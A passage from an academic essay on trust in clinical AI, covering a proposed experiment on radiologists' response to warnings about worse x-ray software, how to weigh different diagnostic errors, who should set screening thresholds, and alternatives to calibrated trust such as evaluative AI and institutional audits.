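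From this they derive requirements such as transparent reporting, a representative ethics board, and help for companies in dealing with ethical problems. They then assess KI-Med, a network in northern Germany that grew out of a publicly funded project. KI-Med had a platform for responsible innovation, but only one of its nine research projects had completed the full process of planning for ethical problems. Project leaders had set the network's values from above, and it lacked the resources to do its planned research on what patients and physicians prefer.

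This study avoids the is-ought gap because it starts from norms and uses facts to show how far KI-Med falls short of them. Its weak point is the link between its requirements and its goal of justified trust. Herzog and colleagues believe that ethics boards and reporting would make such trust more likely, but acknowledge that many of their proposals lack empirical evidence. An ethics board might lead a company to disclose that its software performs poorly on portable films, or the company might advertise the board in its brochure without disclosing any weaknesses. Researchers could compare companies that go through the planning process with similar ones that don't, and count the weaknesses each discloses before a customer discovers them.

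### A study of warnings

A good test of a philosophical claim requires that the claim have observable consequences, that a rival claim predict something different, and that researchers state their moral premise before they see the data. Nguyen's account suits such a test because it predicts that people who trust something will tend to dismiss ordinary reasons for doubting it. On Ferrario and colleagues' account, people who trust something have merely stopped checking it, so they might respond normally to a warning.

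The difference matters for the x-ray software that uses a green tick to mark films as needing no review. If an update doubles the share of pneumonias the software misses and the maker notifies radiologists, will those who have long relied on the tick start reading the ticked films again?

The study would use archived films with known diagnoses, so no patient's care would depend on the result. Half of the radiologists, chosen at random, would work with the software for six weeks and learn the correct diagnosis after each film. The others would only study a case-by-case record of the same readings, so both groups would have the same evidence about the software's accuracy. The researchers would then install a version that misses twice as many cases. They would send a randomly chosen half of each group a notice with the new miss rate and an explanation that the old record no longer applies. They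 would not tell the other half about the change until the study was over.

At the start of each session, before and after the update, the radiologists would choose what share of the ticked films to read themselves. Because they would have to choose each time, leaving the films unread couldn't be mere habit. Reading more films would take longer, as it does at work. Afterwards, they would say how many cases of pneumonia they thought the software now missed, which would show whether they had taken in the notice.

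Nguyen's account predicts that the notice will change the behaviour of the experienced users less than that of the newcomers, even among those who know the new figure. Suppose it leads newcomers to read 30 percentage points more of the ticked films, and experienced users only 15. The researchers then need to detect a difference of 15 points between the two effects. If radiologists' choices have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires

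*n* = 4 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 15² ≈ 87

radiologists in each of the four groups, or about 350 in all. Taking account of each person's choices before the update would reduce this. If the earlier and later choices had a correlation of 0.7, about 180 radiologists would be enough.

The researchers should also ask a defender of Nguyen's account to agree beforehand that the notice is an ordinary reason for doubt. Otherwise, if experienced users responded strongly, the defender could say that a doubling of missed pneumonias would shake anybody's trust.

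The moral premise could come from Nickel's account. If a maker invites radiologists to leave a question to its software and the software gets worse, the maker must correct their reliance by means that can be expected to work.

| Result after the notice | Nguyen's claim | What the maker should do, given the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced users know the new figure but respond less than newcomers | Supported | Switch the tick off until users have tested the new version |
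| Both groups respond strongly and about equally | Not supported | A clear notice may be enough |
| Neither group responds much | Not supported, since long use makes no difference | Find something better than a notice for everyone |
| Experienced users respond less and still believe the old figure | Unclear, because they may have missed the notice or dismissed it | Make sure that users have understood before the update goes live |

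The study couldn't test the premise in the last column. Someone might hold instead that a professional who understands a warning is responsible for acting on it. On that view, the result in the first row would count against the radiologists, the hospital should discipline or retrain them, and the maker has done all it needed to.

An experiment in the style Earp and colleagues describe could at least measure how widely people share each view. Patients and radiologists would read about a pneumonia that a radiologist missed after ignoring such a notice. The screen would have displayed "no review needed" in one version and "review every film" in the other. If participants consistently blamed the maker more in the first version, that would lend Nickel's premise some support. The support would be weaker if the radiologists blamed the maker and the patients blamed the radiologist.

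## Is calibrated trust the right goal?

A study can show whether radiologists check more films after a warning, but not whether they check enough. Judging that requires a standard, and most researchers use some version of calibrated trust. Applying it means deciding which answers are correct and how bad each mistake is, so the standard is not as purely factual as it looks. Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Between map and maze*, reviewed 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI and found that the literature on "appropriate" trust doesn't address who defines what is appropriate.

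### What counts as correct?

Experimenters usually compare advice with a reference diagnosis, which can be disputable. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, give the example of sepsis in children, a condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. Under the current international criteria, a child has sepsis if they have a confirmed or suspected infection and score at least two points for failing organs. In practice, "suspected" means a doctor ordered a test for microbes, and doctors order too many of these tests.

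A child's organs may be failing for a reason other than sepsis when a doctor orders the test as a precaution. Once the test is ordered, the child meets the criteria. A colleague who rejects a program's sepsis alert would then count as under-relying on the program, although she may be right that the child doesn't have sepsis. If the first doctor hadn't ordered the test, the same decision would have counted as appropriate reliance.

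A program can also give correct answers to the wrong question. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* includes the case of an American program that allocated extra care. If "correct" meant predicting patients' costs, a manager could have relied on the program appropriately and still overlooked sick Black patients.

Even a correct answer to the right question may not help the patient. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites a trial in which doctors detected a rise in CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, earlier than usual and began chemotherapy earlier, but the patients didn't live longer. A doctor who followed a correct alert about the marker would score well on a measure of reliance without helping her patient.

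### Which mistakes are worse?

Readers A and B each read the same 200 films with the software's help. A abandoned 9 correct readings after seeing wrong advice and missed 9 chances to be corrected, while B abandoned 3 and missed 18. If abandoning a correct reading is *w* times as bad as missing a correction, we can add up each reader's losses and compare them with those of two simpler policies.

| Policy | Correct readings abandoned | Corrections missed | Total loss | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 10 |
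| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader A | 9 | 9 | 9*w* + 9 | 18 | 36 | 99 |
| Reader B | 3 | 18 | 3*w* + 18 | 21 | 27 | 48 |
| Always follow the software | 15 | 0 | 15*w* | 15 | 45 | 150 |
| Ignore the software | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

B does better than A when 3*w* + 18 is less than 9*w* + 9, which happens when *w* exceeds 1.5. With these numbers, always following the software does better than either reader when *w* is below 1.5. B has the lowest loss when *w* is between 1.5 and 9, and above 9 the department should switch the software off. A is never the best of the four. So the choice of *w* determines both which radiologist relies on the software better and whether anybody should second-guess the software at all.

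An untreated pneumonia does a patient the same harm whether the radiologist missed it on her own or by following the software. If only harm to patients matters, and accepting wrong advice does as much harm on average as rejecting correct advice, *w* should be 1. But the harms may differ. If the software's errors are mostly false alarms, a radiologist who accepts them prescribes needless antibiotics, while the correct advice she rejects may have pointed to real pneumonias. In that case, *w* should be below 1. It should be above 1 if the software tends to overlook faint patches and she tends to raise false alarms.

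Someone might also set *w* above 1 because of responsibility. If a radiologist abandons a correct diagnosis because of the software, her patient can complain that the hospital made his care worse by installing it, whereas a patient she would have misdiagnosed anyway can complain only that the software didn't prevent the mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and experiments on reliance can't resolve that disagreement.

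Clinicians have views about which errors are worse. In *Navigating the Complexity of Lung Cancer Surveillance Practices*, most of those interviewed would rather a tool raise more false alarms than miss a returning cancer, though one warned of "over biopsying benign things". Staff interviewed for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* worried that software which flags too much would send more patients for CT scans, delay diagnoses and raise costs.

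### Who should decide?

The person who sets the software's threshold often makes the decision, whether or not they think of it as a moral one. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a procedure in which the clinical team sees how many alerts each threshold would produce, how many would be right, and how many cases they would catch. The team then chooses a threshold, taking its workload into account.

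*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* quantifies such a choice by simulating an AI program that removes low-risk mammograms from radiologists' queue. At a cautious threshold, radiologists would have 41,127 fewer mammograms to read, and the program would miss up to 49 cancers. At a less cautious one, they would have 85,220 fewer to read, and it would miss up to 223. Moving to the less cautious threshold would mean up to one more missed cancer for roughly every 250 additional mammograms that radiologists don't read. The paper deliberately doesn't recommend either threshold.

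A radiology manager knows what it costs to read 250 mammograms but has no special authority on whether saving that money is worth a missed cancer. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* warns that clinical AI can amplify the values of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers. These groups have their own interests, and an insurer may well prefer fewer scans.

When a decision affects one patient, the software can display a probability and let the patient and doctor decide how much risk to accept. They can't make that choice case by case when the software uses a threshold to sort everyone's mammograms before anyone has looked at them. The hospital has to set one threshold for everyone, so it should consult the women it screens and tell them what it chose.

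A single total also doesn't show which patients bear the mistakes. In the 200-film example, always following the software gets 30 more films right than a reader working alone. But in the version where 20 of the 60 disagreements were over films from portable machines, the reader was right on 12 of those and the software on 8, so following the software gets four fewer portable films right. Hospitals use portable machines mainly for patients who are too ill to go to the x-ray room, so the sickest patients would get less accurate readings and the benefit would go to other patients. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* asks hospitals to distribute harms and benefits fairly as well as to weigh them. A hospital can't distribute them fairly unless it has recorded which machine took each film.

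### When nobody knows the right question

These problems concern how to apply the standard, but Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think it is the wrong standard for many decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance and the hiker followed its advice, so the usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance. They wouldn't record whether the hiker should have been looking for the shortest path or waiting for the fog to clear.

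Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between *small-world* and *large-world* problems. In a small-world problem, people know their options and everything that might happen, and they know or could find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknowable, and people may still be working out what they want. Leonard Savage, whose work is a foundation of expected utility theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large-world problems.

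Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to compare the advice with. That answer must not change while people use the system, and their goals and options must be settled. Deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but deciding whether to continue life support often doesn't.

A program might give an unconscious woman of 80, on a ventilator with severe pneumonia, a 3% chance of leaving hospital alive. Even if that estimate is accurate, her doctors still have to decide whether 3% is too small a chance to justify continuing treatment. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, point out that any cut-off, such as 1% or 0.1%, is arbitrary, and that a patient can reasonably want a treatment that will probably fail if the alternative is certain death. If the doctors withdraw treatment, she will die,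 and the prediction will seem to have been right. A program that learns from such deaths could predict steadily lower chances of survival.

Her own wishes aren't a firm benchmark either. Prince and colleagues cite research in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care, and families and other surrogates misjudged patients' preferences in a third to a half of cases. The goal of her care may also be unsettled. Her family might want three more days so that her son can fly home, but a program that predicts survival to discharge would count those three days as a failure.

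Prince and colleagues still think AI could help by making the prognosis more accurate or listing the points on which the family and the doctors disagree. They also discuss a hypothetical program that would learn from a patient's records and writing to predict what she would have chosen. But they don't think machine learning can determine what chance of benefit is worth pursuing.

Part of this large-world decision is a small-world question: how likely she is to survive. Doctors who believed a figure of 3% when the true chance was 30% might let her die when she could have recovered. Calibration matters a great deal there, and Benk and Sokol object only to using it as a general-purpose standard. Their hiker is also a weaker example than the woman on the ventilator. Jacovi and colleagues would ask what the hiker trusted the tool to do. A hiker who trusted it to measure distances but not to find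 shelter would have had well-calibrated trust, though calibration couldn't have made the hiker think of shelter.

Benk and Sokol distinguish between working out the goals and options, choosing how to decide, and choosing an option. Trusting an AI system is one way of deciding, because it delegates the choice. The woman's doctors and family could decide in other ways, such as continuing treatment for three days and then reviewing it. An experiment that measured only whether they accepted the program's output would leave out how they worked out the goals and options and how they chose to decide.

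### Does a fair test need a complete problem?

One reply is that researchers should define the decisions they study more carefully. Guo and colleagues' measure, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker, does this. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set out what a complete definition needs. Participants have to know what might be true, what they can do, and how the information they see relates to the truth. They also need a scoring rule, which gives the value of each action in each situation. The best decision is the one with the highest expected score, even if it turns out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has decided well even if the day stays dry.

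The scoring rule contains a value judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, and missing it is *m* times as bad as giving needless antibiotics, then treating the patient does less expected harm when 0.3*m* is greater than 0.7, or *m* is above about 2.3. A radiologist who thinks a missed pneumonia is five times as bad should therefore treat. Experimenters who count both errors equally would mark her down for it, and might report a bias when they only disagree with her about values.

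Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and 3 of those gave it only to some groups. Only 7 of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge them.

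Hullman and colleagues accept that an experiment that doesn't fully specify the decision problem can still show that AI advice changed people's accuracy. It can't show that people decided badly, because they weren't told enough to know what a good decision would be. This is a fair warning about some clinical studies. The nurses who accepted half of the wrong recommendations knew that each case was worth ten points, but they had to learn from experience that the AI was wrong more often than right, so some of their early acceptances may have been reasonable.

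Researchers who reject Bayesian decision theory, which underlies this standard, can use another theory, but Hullman and colleagues want them to defend it with equal rigour. They think studies that explore what people value are descriptive and shouldn't be used to judge anyone's decisions.

Benk and Sokol welcome the finding that so many experiments are underspecified, but they object that this remedy rules out the settings that interest them most. Researchers could make the problem well defined by telling participants that the woman's survival is worth 100 points and her death nothing. But participants would then no longer face the family's problem, which is partly to work out what survival in her condition would be worth to her.

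Hullman and colleagues are right that we can't score two doctors' decisions about her without saying what a good decision would be. But we can criticise a decision without a complete scoring rule. If she had written a letter about her wishes and the doctors withdrew treatment without reading it, they made a mistake on any plausible view of her interests. Researchers could count such omissions. Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well its structure represents the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable. Researchers would need examples this specific to use that standard in an experiment.

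For simpler problems, Hullman and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers first study how people weigh the possible outcomes, then give those weights to new participants as the scoring rule. For instance, patients could supply a value for *w*, and researchers could tell radiologists that value before testing them. Researchers would still have to decide what to do when patients disagreed.

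### Does calibrating trust discourage checking?

In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar worry that teaching clinicians to calibrate their trust may be self-defeating, even for x-rays. If trusting a system means relying on it while checking it less, as Ferrario and colleagues hold, then a course in calibrated trust teaches the attitude that makes clinicians stop checking.

This isn't quite a contradiction, because checking takes time and a good course could teach clinicians when they can safely do less of it and when they can't. But checking is also how they later find out that their trust is out of date. In the department where the update raised the number of pneumonias with a green tick from 20 a year to 40, radiologists who re-read one ticked film in ten would have the chance to catch about two of these a year before the update and four after it. That difference is too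 small for anyone to recalibrate their trust from it.

### What could replace it?

Hanhart and Zohar propose replacing calibrated trust with *calibrated reliance*, which means judging each output case by case, however much the institutions behind it deserve trust. An examiner could test this by asking a trainee when she would reject the system's output. For x-rays, the main change would be that the clinician keeps asking whether to rely on each output. Researchers would still count correct and incorrect decisions, and somebody would still have to choose *w*.

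They want her to keep asking even when the system agrees with her, because they think agreement makes her more certain without giving her better grounds. That goes too far, because agreement was good evidence in the 200-film example. Each reader alone was right on 70% of the films, but on the 140 films where reader and software agreed, they were right 125 times, or 89%. Both were still wrong on the other 15, and measures based only on disagreements would miss those mistakes. It may be worth re-examining 140 films to find 15 mistakes in some departments, but few have the time.

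Other researchers would change what the system offers. Sokol and colleagues object that most "decision support" gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their judgement. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, which presents evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of recommending one. This approach suits large-world decisions better because it can raise possibilities nobody had considered. For the woman on the ventilator, a program might gather what she had said over the years for and against this kind of treatment.

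There is little evidence yet that such support improves care. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied clinicians deciding how to treat sepsis and found that different pieces of information from the AI prompted them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions. The clinicians valued information that addressed the part of the decision they were working on and added to what they knew. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cautions that evaluative AI takes more mental effort to use and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

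It can also steer people. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) allows the system to rank the possible diagnoses, as long as nobody treats the ranking as a final decision. But the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment usually agreed with the first diagnosis on GPT-4's ranked list, even when that diagnosis was wrong. Researchers need to test whether showing the evidence against each diagnosis prevents people from accepting a wrong one.

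They would also need different measures, since there may be no recommendation to accept or reject. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should look beyond trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task, and study whatever value clinicians get from AI in realistic settings. That would capture uses that a reliance score misses, but researchers should still count errors, because clinicians can value a tool that misleads them.

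A third option is to rely less on anyone's attitude and more on holding institutions accountable. Piehl and colleagues found that 66 of the 82 papers they reviewed left out the wider social and institutional setting of trust. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes matching the amount of checking to the clinical risk, with a quick review for a routine draft and a formal audit for a claim about medical evidence. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* treats trust as depending on who takes responsibility for an output.

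For the green tick, this is the most promising of the three. Before installing an update, the hospital could run it on an archive of 500 films with confirmed pneumonia. It would find about 40 misses instead of 20, which would be hard to overlook however much the radiologists trusted the old version. The test wouldn't help a radiologist with an unusual patient, or help the family of the woman on the ventilator work out what she wanted. The hospital would also have to decide beforehand how many misses it will tolerate. It has a financial interest in setting a high limit, so someone outside the hospital should review the figure, and patients should be able to see it.
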